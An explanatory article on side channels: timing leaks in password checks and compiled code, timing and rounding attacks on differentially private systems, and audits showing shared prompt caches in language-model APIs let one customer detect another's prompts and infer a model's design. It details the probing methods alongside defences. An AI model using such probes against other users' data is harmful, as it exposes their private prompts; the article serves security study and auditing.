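# Unintended information channels in AI systems: how timing, message size and other secondary outputs leak facts

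## What a side channel is and why a correct system can have one

A side channel is an observable effect of a system that lets someone infer a secret, although nobody meant the effect to carry information. The most familiar example is running time. Others are message sizes, power consumption, a chip's electromagnetic radiation and the state of a memory cache that several programs share. Side channels first became a serious worry in cryptography, where attackers recovered secret keys by timing the programs that used them. They also occur in AI systems. A language model that serves many customers may return the right text to every one of them, but the delay before the text arrives can still reveal what another customer asked earlier. Whoever measures the effect, such as another customer or someone watching the network, is called the observer.

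A system is correct if it meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. A correct system can still have a side channel.

### A password checker

Suppose a program protects an account with a password of eight lower-case letters. It compares a guess with the stored password letter by letter and returns "no" at the first mismatch, or "yes" if all eight letters match. The result is always correct, but a "no" takes longer to arrive when more letters at the start of the guess are right. A guess with a wrong first letter takes one comparison, while one that first differs at the fourth letter takes four.

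An attacker with a precise enough clock begins with 26 guesses that differ only in the first letter. The guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer than the rest. The attacker keeps that letter and repeats the process for each later position, except that the program's "yes" identifies the correct eighth letter. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Without the clock, the attacker learns from each "no" only that one password is wrong, and there are 26⁸ = 208,827,064,576 possible passwords, about a billion times as many. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker would have to repeat each guess and average the times, but even a thousand repeats of every guess would take only 208,000 requests.

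The usual fix is to always compare all eight letters. *DALC-CT* (2026), a paper on checking low-level code for timing leaks, gives this as a common example of constant-time programming. Constant-time code avoids any branch or memory access that depends on a secret, so that its running time does not depend on the secret either. Every wrong guess then takes as long as a right one. The slowdown is too small to notice for eight letters, but it is much larger in systems that rely on shortcuts such as stopping early for their speed.

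### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) listed paths like this one in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who gives private data to a service program owned by someone else. The operating system can already stop the service from opening files it has no right to open. The confinement problem is the harder problem of ensuring that the service cannot pass the customer's data to its owner by any route.

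Some of the routes on the list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. A less obvious one is to encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. The service can also use file locks. Suppose the system stops a program from opening a file that another program already has open for writing. The service either opens a file or leaves it alone. The owner's program then tries to open the same file, and whether it succeeds conveys one bit. With two more files as clocks, the two programs can exchange a steady stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed. This channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code gets the information through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

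He sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. The service in his story sends information deliberately, and people now use "covert channel" to mean an effect that a sender exploits on purpose to pass information that policy forbids. A side channel has no such sender, as with the password checker, which nobody wrote to disclose the password. The physical effect may be identical in the two cases, but a deliberate sender can choose an efficient code, while the observer of a side channel can use only what the system happens to emit.

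Lampson's remedy is masking. The customer decides in advance what goes into each channel, and the operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Lampson conceded that enforcement might use a lot of computing resources. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry, which would use less. He doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

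### Why correctness does not rule out a leak

An ordinary specification defines correct behavior for each run separately. The password checker's specification requires it to answer "yes" if the guess equals the password and "no" otherwise. One run with a wrong answer is enough to show that the program violates this specification.

Consider two runs with the guess "mazurkas". In one, the stored password is "marigold", and the program answers "no" after three comparisons. In the other, the password is "tortoise", and the program answers "no" after one. Both answers are correct, and taking three comparisons would be harmless if every password led to three. The leak is the difference between the runs, so a rule about individual runs cannot express it.

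Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a requirement that does compare runs, and called it noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine to which several users submit actions, each of which returns an output. Suppose Alice must have no influence on what Bob sees. Let α be any sequence of actions by all the users, and let purge(α, Bob) be the same sequence without the actions of Alice and of anyone else who must not influence Bob. The machine is secure for Bob if, for every α and every action a that Bob might take next,

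output of a after α = output of a after purge(α, Bob).

Bob's action can reveal something about what happened before it. If the result of any action available to Bob could depend on something Alice did, the machine fails the test. The same applies to secrets that are not actions, such as a stored password. What an observer sees must stay the same when only the secret changes.

The result of the test then depends on what counts as an output. A server whose delays depend on Alice's requests passes if the model of the server includes only the text it returns, but fails if the model also includes the delays. A proof of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a published result can depend on one person's data, has the same gap if it covers the result but not the time taken to compute it. Some systems also can't satisfy strict noninterference and still be useful. A password checker,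 for example, has to answer differently for different passwords. A sensible requirement for it is that any two passwords that lead to the same answer also lead to the same running time.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) formalized the contrast between the two sorts of requirement in *Hyperproperties*. They describe a run as a trace, the sequence of states the system goes through, and a system as the set T of all its traces. An ordinary requirement is a set P of acceptable traces. The system meets it if T ⊆ P, which can be checked one trace at a time. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and so a set of sets of traces. The system meets it if T as a whole is a member of H. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system has. An upper limit on a service's mean response time over all runs is another example, because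 the response time of a single run doesn't determine whether the mean is within the limit.

For some important versions of noninterference, two finite runs are enough to show a violation if they have the same public inputs but different secrets and different observations. Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can verify such a requirement by pairing the system with a copy of itself and checking an ordinary property of the pair, such as whether the observer sees the same thing in both copies. An audit, which is a planned test of whether a secondary output depends on a secret, makes the same kind of comparison using measurements instead of a proof.

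### Refinement can break secrecy

Engineers usually turn a specification into a working system in steps. Computer scientists call a step a refinement if the new version does only things that the old version allowed. Refinement is safe for ordinary requirements, because if every behaviour of the old version was acceptable, every behaviour of the new one is too.

Secrecy does not always carry over from a specification to a program that refines it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that holds a secret bit h and whose specification lets it output 0, 1 or the value of h. The set of possible outputs is 0 and 1 whatever h is, so it does not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs h reveals the secret, yet it is a valid refinement by the ordinary definition because the specification allows each of its runs.

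The requirements sure to survive refinement are those that stay true when traces are removed from the system. One is observational determinism, under which runs that look alike to the observer at the start must look alike throughout. Generalized noninterference is looser and does not always survive. It allows a system to behave unpredictably as long as certain other traces exist to hide the secret, and a refinement may remove those traces.

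Most specifications leave running time open in this way. A specification that does not mention time permits any running time, including one that varies with the secret, so an engineer who picks the fastest method for each input has implemented it correctly. *Breaking the Model*, by Clark, Stepney and Chivers, mentions timing channels as an example of what refinement can introduce.

### Compilers that keep the output and change the timing

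Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, routinely make changes that preserve a function's result but alter its running time. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives a simple example. A function has two branches, and a comparison between part of a key and a fixed number determines which one runs. The programmer has given both branches the same amount of arithmetic so that they take equally long. But one branch contains the expression 2 × 15 + 3 three times, and the compiler computes it once and multiplies the result by three. The function still returns the same result, but that branch is now shorter, so an observer who can time the function learns which branch ran and therefore something about the key.

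This optimisation has a sound formal proof of correctness. D'Silva and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that such proofs describe the state of the program (its variables and memory) but not the state of the underlying machine or how long the program takes to run.

The repaired password checker faces the same danger, because the compiler may put back the early exit that the programmer removed. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes how an optimising compiler can detect what a constant-time comparison of two stretches of memory computes and replace it with a version that is faster on average but leaks.

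Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how common this is in cryptographic libraries, whose developers try hard to prevent it. They compiled eight libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. They ran the code in an emulator with different secrets and compared the traces. Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) had a branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had a memory access that did. One library had a formal proof that its source code was free of such dependencies, but some of its binaries had them. Its programmers had replaced a branch with arithmetic on bits. LLVM simplified the arithmetic to a choice between two values and, for some processors, implemented that choice as a branch.

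Not every dependency of this kind can be used in an attack, and the mainstream processors had fewer of them. Still, the method cannot rule out leaks it did not find, so the true rates may well be higher.

The problem looks manageable for code this small. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, found that a handful of optimisation passes cause most of the leaks. Switching those passes off with ordinary compiler settings removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code in their benchmark, with little loss of speed. The evaluation in *FreeSBee* (2026), a compilation pipeline for constant-time code, tests the finished binary in two ways. A static analysis compares the best and worst possible execution times, and a statistical test on real measurements checks whether any remaining variation is related to the secret.

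### How to measure a leak

Timings on a real machine vary from run to run even when the secret stays the same. So "the observer sees the same thing" has to mean that the observations follow the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. If two secrets produce different distributions, the distance between them measures the size of the leak.

Suppose a secret has two equally likely cases. In case A another customer has sent a certain prompt, and in case B nobody has. Let P(x) be the probability that the observer measures x in case A, and Q(x) the probability of the same measurement in case B. The total variation distance between them is

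TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible measurements. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no measurement can occur in both cases. The observer's best strategy is to guess whichever case makes the actual measurement more likely, and this guess is right with probability ½ + ½ TV(P, Q). The observer's advantage is how far this beats guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1:

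advantage = 2 × (probability of being right) − 1.

For the best strategy, the advantage is exactly the total variation distance.

Say a server responds quickly 80% of the time in case A and 30% of the time in case B. The observer sends one probe, a request sent only to learn something from how the system responds, and guesses A if the response is quick and B if it is slow. The guess is right 80% of the time in case A and 70% of the time in case B, so 75% overall. The advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which matches the total variation formula, ½ (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

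Repeated probes can increase a small advantage. If the observer can send three independent probes in the same example and go with the majority, the guess is right 84% of the time and the advantage rises to 0.68. An advantage figure therefore means little without the number of observations. It also assumes that the two cases are equally likely beforehand, so it overstates how much the observer learns when the secret is a rare event. If only one customer in a thousand has sent the prompt, a single quick response raises the probability of case A from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

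### How a language model handles a request

The specification of a language-model service mostly describes the text of its responses. The way the servers produce that text determines what else an observer can measure.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The serving software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

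Before the model generates a response, it has to read the prompt, and the hardware can process many of the prompt's tokens in parallel. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, it compares the current position with the keys of the earlier tokens and weights each token's value by the strength of the match. The server keeps the keys and values in memory because it would otherwise have to recompute them for each new token. In the usual design, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same thousand tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. A provider can save work by storing these in a prompt cache and reusing them.

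Generating text takes longer per token than reading it, because each new token depends on the last one and normally needs its own pass through the model. The time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the response. It includes the trip across the network, any wait in a queue, the reading of the prompt and the first step of generation. A longer prompt increases this delay, and anything that lets the server skip part of the reading reduces it.

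Processing one request at a time would waste most of the hardware's capacity, so servers process requests from different customers together in batches. As a result, one customer's traffic can change the delays another customer sees, much like on the shared machine in Lampson's last example.

Chat services usually stream their responses, sending each piece as soon as the model has generated it. Encryption stops someone watching the network from reading the words, but that person can still see when each piece is sent and, unless the service adds padding, its length.

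## Differentially private systems whose running time is not private

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, usually by adding random noise. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google use it to publish statistics, and some developers use it to train models on sensitive records. The guarantee is a theorem, which makes the system's specification unusually exact, but the standard theorem covers only the result, not the running time.

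### The guarantee

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. Let M be a randomised program that takes a dataset and returns a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. If ε = 1, it can make the result at most about 2.7 times as likely. δ (delta) allows for rare failures of that limit, and developers usually keep it tiny, such as one in 100,000. When δ is 0, the guarantee is called "pure".

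Each further query reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. A data owner can therefore set a limit on the total, called the privacy budget, and refuse all queries once it is reached.

A system can protect a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, and noise with scale 1/ε is enough to hide that change. With ε = 0.1, the average error is about 10, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands. Someone trying to tell whether a particular person is in the data gets an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.05, which means guessing right at most 52.5% of the time.

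### A count that takes a second too long

Suppose a clinic lets outside researchers query its patient database. Each query contains a short piece of code that the system runs on every patient's row. One researcher asks how many patients are over 40, but adds an instruction to wait one second if the row belongs to Anna Kowalska.

The system adds noise to the count, so the answer reveals almost nothing about her. But it arrives after 0.3 seconds if she is not a patient and after 1.3 seconds if she is, so the researcher's advantage is close to 1 after a single query.

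The definition captures this failure once the running time counts as part of the result. Let S be the set of outcomes that take longer than one second. Its probability is nearly 1 with her row and nearly 0 without it, so the inequality holds only if δ is nearly 1, and then it guarantees nothing. This is a covert channel because the researcher wrote the pause to get the information out.

### PINQ, Airavat and Fuzz

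In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) examined two systems that accepted code from untrusted researchers: PINQ, an extension of the programming language C#, and Airavat, which processed large datasets across many machines. The attacker in their study had only a network connection and saw the answer, its arrival time and whether the system refused the query.

Both systems had the timing channel. PINQ also let the code for one row set a variable that the code for later rows could read. One embarrassing record could then change the contribution of every row after it, a far larger effect than the noise was meant to hide. The code could also use up some of the privacy budget when it found the record, so the researcher could detect the record by checking how much budget was left.

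Airavat fixed how much of the privacy budget a query would use before running it, so the budget attack did not work there. To stop code from passing information between rows, it rejected the entire query if any code tried to write to a shared variable. The rejection could itself leak information, because an attacker could write code that attempted such a write only if it found a certain record, and then see whether the query was rejected.

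The designers of both systems knew about covert channels. Airavat's designers had argued that the timing channel could carry very little data. Haeberlen and colleagues replied that limiting the channel's rate is not enough here, because the secret can be a single bit.

The Fuzz system closes the budget channel by working out how much of the privacy budget each query will use from its code, before the query runs. Its query language has no shared variables. To close the timing channel, Fuzz gives the code for each row a fixed period, waiting if the code finishes early and stopping it if it runs over. When Fuzz stops the code, it uses a default value that the researcher supplied in advance. The default lies within the range of values the row could have contributed, so one person's data still can't move the total by more than the noise allows for. Stopping the whole query would not work, because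 the attacker would see that it had stopped.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested five malicious queries with and without the protection. On the unprotected system, the target's presence changed the running time by 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for four of the queries and by 6 milliseconds for the fifth. On Fuzz, the difference was below one microsecond for all five. Three ordinary queries on 10,000 rows took between 2.5 and 6.8 times as long on Fuzz as on the unprotected system, mostly because of the waiting. The running time still depends on the number of rows, so the size of the database has to be public.

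Andrysco and colleagues later extracted information from Fuzz by exploiting the fact that processors take longer to perform the same arithmetic operation on some numbers than on others. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) describes this and presents further attacks on differentially private systems. Ordinary database software has similar weaknesses. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks that exploit the shortcuts databases take to run queries faster. Its attack on CHORUS, a differentially private system that Uber had released as open source, recovered millions of values perfectly with a total ε below 1.

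### Rounded numbers

Most proofs of differential privacy assume that the noise can be any real number. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this rounding leaves gaps in the noise, and that the gaps fall in different places for different true answers. All four general-purpose differentially private systems then publicly available were vulnerable.

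A calculator that keeps three significant digits has the same problem. Suppose the true answer is either 0 or 1, and the released answer is 0.0123. If the truth is 0, the noise was 0.0123, which the calculator can represent. If the truth is 1, the noise would have to be −0.9877, which needs four digits. The calculator would round that to −0.988 and release 0.012 instead. So the truth must be 0, however much noise the system was supposed to add. Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter* explains that in standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding noise to 1 always produces a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, while adding it to 0 may not.

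Jin and colleagues extended the attack to Gaussian noise, the usual choice for training models privately. This training works out how each example in a small batch would change the model's parameters, limits the size of each example's contribution, sums the contributions and adds noise to every parameter's total. A common way of generating Gaussian noise turns two random integers into two noise values. An observer who has both noisy results can subtract a guess at the true values, run the formula backwards and check whether the result is a whole number, as it must be if the guess is right.

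The attack was tested on Opacus, Facebook's library for private training, with a small model that reads handwritten digits. The observer was a server that received noisy updates from users' devices and tried to tell whether one image in a batch of 64 had been swapped for another. It was right up to 92.56% of the time when the rest of the batch showed a single digit from 1 to 9 and the new image was a 0. When the batch was an ordinary mix of digits, it did no better than chance. Adding more noise made the attack on single-digit batches more effective, because floating-point numbers are further apart at larger values.

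This violates differential privacy, whose guarantee is supposed to hold for every batch, including unusual ones. The practical danger is narrower, because the attack needs the individual noisy updates, which users of a finished model do not normally see. It also seems possible to fix the problem without losing accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained models with noise restricted to a fine grid of values, which avoids the gaps, and these models were as accurate as those trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

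### The time it takes to draw noise

Restricting noise to a grid opened a timing channel. One popular method tosses a biased coin until it comes up heads and uses the number of tosses as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes more time. Google's library used a search instead, which also took longer to reach large values because they are less likely. This is a side channel because even an honest query leaks.

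Suppose an observer knows that a true sum is either 10,000 or 15,000, and the released answer is 12,000. The noise was therefore either 2,000 or −3,000. With ε = 1, the answer alone favours 10,000 by a factor of only 1.2. If the observer also sees that the noise took as long to draw as noise of size 2,000 usually does, they have much stronger evidence for 10,000.

Jin and colleagues timed millions of draws on an otherwise idle processor core and found that, for both methods, the average time increased linearly with the size of the noise. They then attacked a private sum of credit amounts, in which one person could contribute up to 5,000. The attack identified the right dataset 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% as ε rose to 10.

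Those success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because an observer who ignores timing and picks whichever candidate sum is closer to the released answer is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The attack therefore gained nothing measurable from the timing. The straight-line relationship is better evidence that the channel exists. It is less clear how much a remote observer could learn from it, because the timing differences are only microseconds. Private training is even harder to attack, since the observer sees only the total time for thousands of draws.

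A system can close this channel without slowing down much. In the credit example, making every draw take 41 microseconds, slightly more than the longest typical draw, added 10.5% to the running time. A system can also generate its noise in advance, when nobody is timing it.

### Including time in the guarantee

Fixing each sampler or query system separately does not define what it means for running time to be private. Strict noninterference would require the same distribution of running times for every dataset, which usually means making every run as slow as the slowest. Differential privacy requires only that the distributions be similar for neighbouring datasets.

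Ratliff and Vadhan (2024), in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, build on a definition by Ben Dov, David, Naor and Tzalik that applies the usual inequality to the result and the running time together. Let Y and T be the result and running time on D, and Y′ and T′ those on its neighbour D′. For every set S of pairs of a result and a time,

Pr[(Y, T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[(Y′, T′) ∈ S] + δ.

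This has to hold whatever state the machine is in beforehand, such as what its memory caches contain.

Protecting the output and the running time separately is not enough. Ratliff and Vadhan give the example of a program that holds a secret bit and outputs a random bit. It takes six instructions if the output equals the secret and seven if it doesn't. Whatever the secret is, both outputs are equally likely and so are both running times, so neither the output nor the running time reveals anything about the secret on its own. Together they reveal it completely. For example, an output of 0 after seven instructions means that the secret is 1.

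One remedy is to wait for a random time before releasing the result. This requires a bound t on how much one person's data can change the running time when the result is the same. For a noisy sum on an idealised machine, an extra row takes 3 instructions and each unit of noise takes 5. If each person contributes at most 1 to the sum, t = 3 + 5 = 8 instructions.

The program then draws a delay from a Laplace distribution with centre μ and scale t/ε, cut off at zero and at some maximum. The running time is now (ε, δ)-private, given the result, with

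δ = 2e^(−ε(μ − t)/t).

The ε and δ for the time add to those for the result. δ cannot be zero with this method because a delay cannot be negative, so a very short total time may be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour. A larger μ makes such times rarer.

For the noisy sum, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million require an average delay of about 124 instructions, plus a fixed overhead of fewer than 2,000 instructions to draw the delay. Padding every run to the time needed for the largest possible dataset could take billions of instructions. For the query with the one-second pause, t is one second, so the same protection requires an average delay of 15.5 seconds, or almost two and a half minutes at ε = 0.1. The system would also have to stop the researcher from writing a longer pause, so it would still need time limits like those in Fuzz.

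The proofs assume that every instruction takes one unit of time, which is not true of real processors. Ratliff and Vadhan think the method could also work on real processors, because it needs only an upper limit on how much one person's data can change the running time, not an exact prediction of the running time. They added a trial version to OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, and state that it gives no guarantee against someone with a physical clock.

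When the number of rows must stay secret and has no upper limit, the delay method also works only for programs whose running time grows no faster than linearly with that number. This excludes ordinary sorting and the common ways of computing a median that rely on it. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, avoid the restriction by first making a rough private estimate of the number of rows, discarding any rows beyond the estimate and then running a program designed for datasets up to that size. This achieves δ = 0, with some loss of accuracy.

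Some chance of a useless answer is provably unavoidable under a pure guarantee. A program given an empty dataset finishes quickly. Anything that can happen with one dataset must have some chance of happening with every other, so the program must sometimes finish just as quickly on a huge dataset, with an answer that is useless for it. How rare this can be depends on the machine. If the program can look up the number of rows and draw large random numbers in one step each, the chance of a useless answer shrinks as the dataset grows. Otherwise the chance can be made small, but it stays above a fixed level however large the dataset is.

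### What libraries do now

Developers have made more progress on rounding than on timing. Tumult Labs found rounding leaks in the open-source libraries OpenDP, diffprivlib and SmartNoise Core. According to a talk by Desfontaines (2023), OpenDP had fixed its leak, diffprivlib had a fix only for Laplace noise, and SmartNoise Core was no longer maintained. Diffprivlib's maintainers later told Desfontaines that they had never intended the library for production use as it stood, and changed its documentation to make that clearer.

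OpenDP's *Limitations*, a page in its current documentation, warns that the library is not yet hardened against side-channel attacks, including timing. Users must also enable a setting before using components whose proofs assume exact real numbers. The US standards agency NIST now covers the general problem in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which describes "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the mathematics into practice.

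Some newer designs include side channels in the privacy analysis from the start. *MammothDP* (2026), a method for privately training models made of many small decision trees, comes with a proof that it meets Ratliff and Vadhan's definition of timing privacy, though the proof again assumes an idealised machine.

Google has looked for side channels in its Confidential Federated Compute platform, where users' devices upload encrypted data to several virtual machines isolated from the computers that host them. Each machine adds up part of the data and sends its encrypted subtotals to a central machine, which combines them and only then adds the noise. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, show how an insider could exploit the length of the messages carrying these subtotals. The insider creates fake users who each report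 using some app on Android, with Reddit among the apps reported. The message is 190 bytes long if the one real user in the group also reports Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if that user reports Reddit on an iPhone, because the message then needs a new entry.

Google's engineers now pad these messages by a random amount, drawn from a Laplace distribution that is shifted and cut off so that the amount is never negative. Ratliff and Vadhan's delays work in much the same way. The relative overhead of the padding halves each time the number of groups in the data doubles. The engineers also propose randomising the points at which a machine reserves more memory, since someone with access to the host computer can see when it does so. They have no defence yet for the timing of the messages, and list it as open research.

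## Prompt caches that revealed what other customers had asked

A prompt cache saves a provider money and makes responses start sooner. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, it can cut the time to first token by up to 80% and input costs by up to 90%. In 2024, several providers kept a single cache for all their customers. A customer who got an unusually quick response could infer that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

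### Why a matching prompt is faster

On a cache miss, the server computes the keys and values of every token in the prompt, whereas on a hit it loads the stored ones for the matching part from memory. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) estimated the time difference for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Processing one token takes about 0.045 milliseconds at best, while loading its stored keys and values takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. For an opening of 5,000 tokens, that is roughly 225 milliseconds on a miss and 2 on a hit, and the gap is wider for larger models.

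Suppose an investment firm pastes a company's annual report into a prompt and asks for a summary. A rival can find out as follows:

1. The server computes the keys and values for the report and keeps them in the cache.
2. The rival downloads the same report and sends its opening pages to the same provider, asking for a response of only one token.
3. If all customers use one cache, the server finds the matching opening and skips most of the reading, so the response arrives early.
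4. The rival has never sent this report before, so another customer must have.

The rival does not learn who sent the report or what they asked about it. The match must also start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If the firm put its question before the report and the rival did not, the prompts would not match.

The keys and values are the same whether the server computes them or loads them from the cache, so the model's answer does not change. Microsoft tells customers in *Prompt caching* that the cache has no effect on the content of responses "beyond a reduction in latency and cost". A tester who compared only the answers with the cache on and off would miss the leak, because it is in the latency.

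### The Stanford audit

Gu, Li and colleagues tested the APIs of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives responses. The Stanford researchers played both victim and attacker, so they did not need any real customer's prompts.

Each of their prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Each letter counts as one token, so all the prompts were equally long. The chance that two of them begin with the same 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵, so a new prompt could not match anything in the cache by accident.

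For each test, the researchers collected 250 timings in each of two conditions. In the miss condition, the attacker sent a new random prompt. In the hit condition, the victim sent a random prompt between 1 and 25 times, and the attacker then sent a prompt that began the same way. They collected the timings in random order so that a temporary rise in server load would not affect only one condition. They limited each response to one token, which made the total response time equal to the time to first token. More than half of the APIs also disclosed the server's own timing, often in undocumented fields of the response.

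If a provider does not cache prompts, both conditions produce the same distribution of times. Gu and colleagues checked for a difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Here is a small example with five timings per condition, in milliseconds:

- Hit condition: 210, 220, 230, 240, 400
- Miss condition: 380, 390, 410, 420, 430

The test finds the cut-off that best separates the two lists. At 250 milliseconds, 80% of the hit timings and none of the miss timings fall below it. No other cut-off gives a wider gap, so the result is 0.8. (The slow 400-millisecond timing could be from a request that reached a server without the stored copy.) If the cache made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing these ten timings into two groups of five would be equally likely. Ten of them give a gap of at least 0.8 in this direction, so the p-value,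 the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, is 10/252, or about 4%.

The researchers reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and they lowered the threshold further when they ran several versions of a test. A provider that did no caching therefore had at most a one in 100 million chance of being falsely accused at each level of the audit. With 250 timings per condition, a p-value below 10⁻⁸ requires a gap of about 0.27.

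The gap also measures what an observer can learn, because someone who guesses "hit" whenever a response is faster than the cut-off has an advantage equal to the gap.

The audit had four levels, and a model went on to the next only if the researchers had detected caching at the one before:

1. One user sends exactly the same prompt again.
2. The same user sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens but a different ending.
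3. Two users in the same organisation send such prompts. An organisation is an account with shared billing, such as a company's.
4. Two users in different organisations send them.

Even the largest tests, with 25 victim requests for every timing, used only about 34 million tokens each and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

### Seven providers with one cache for everyone

The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7 of them, at least one model had a single cache for all customers.

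| Provider and model | Who used the same cache | Victim requests needed | Observer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.57 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.52 |
| Microsoft Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.43 |
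| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.41 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 | 0.52 |

The advantages in the last column are calculated from the published p-values, using the better of the two clocks where both were available. They are slightly too high because they use the cut-off that worked best on the same data. At Replicate, every timing in the hit condition was shorter than every timing in the miss condition.

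OpenAI and Anthropic had documented that users in the same organisation could share a cache for these chat models, but that different organisations could not. The audit found the same, which is good evidence that it could distinguish between levels of sharing. It needed 25 victim requests for the two embedding models, perhaps because requests went at random to one of several servers, each with its own cache.

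These advantages apply to long prompts that match almost to the end. In further tests on Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, cache hits stayed fairly easy to recognise down to about 1,000 tokens, but detection fell to chance as the prompt or the matching part became shorter. The leak therefore mainly threatened people who sent long documents or filled in long templates, while a one-line question about an illness would have been very hard to detect.

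An observer can't average out timing noise just by repeating a probe. The first probe goes into the cache, so a quick response to the second may only show that the observer sent the first.

### How the cache gave away a model's design

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and those used for embedding come in two main designs. In an encoder, each token's keys and values depend on the whole text, including later tokens, while in a decoder-only model they depend only on that token and the ones before it.

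The OpenAI model responded faster to a prompt that had the same first 95% as an earlier one but a new ending. Gu and colleagues checked that the new ending changed the embedding, to rule out that the service was just returning a stored answer. They concluded that the model, assuming it is a Transformer, is decoder-only, because in an encoder a new ending would change all the stored results and the server could not reuse any of them.

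This secret belonged to the provider, and giving each customer a separate cache would not have protected it, because anyone could run the test with two prompts of their own.

A cache normally leaves the output unchanged, but here it also slightly altered the embeddings. When the researchers sent one prompt 25 times in a row, six responses took between 32 and 39 milliseconds and the others at least 76. The six fast responses contained identical embeddings, in which each number differed from the usual one by about 0.00001 to 0.0001. The server may have stored the keys and values with fewer digits than it used to compute them. A very exact comparison of outputs could therefore have revealed these cache hits, though an ordinary quality test would not have detected the differences.

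### What a negative result means

The audit detected no caching at the other nine providers, but this does not prove that none of them cached prompts. The timings for DeepSeek showed no significant difference (p = 0.75), even though Gu and colleagues knew they were getting cache hits because DeepSeek's API reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache.

Song and colleagues found a timing difference at DeepSeek in an August 2024 survey of 11 services, and again later with much longer documents. They also found one for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that August, but by late December it was no longer stable, although the API still reported cache hits. A timing leak can evidently appear or disappear depending on server load, prompt length or changes by the provider.

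The strict threshold also makes the audit prone to missing weaker leaks. If a provider spread requests over so many servers that only a fifth of the probes reached a stored copy, the gap would be about 0.2 and the audit would most likely miss the leak. It nearly missed the shared cache in OpenAI's embedding model in this way. In the test between organisations, the p-values were above 0.05 with one victim request and with five, and the audit detected the cache only with 25.

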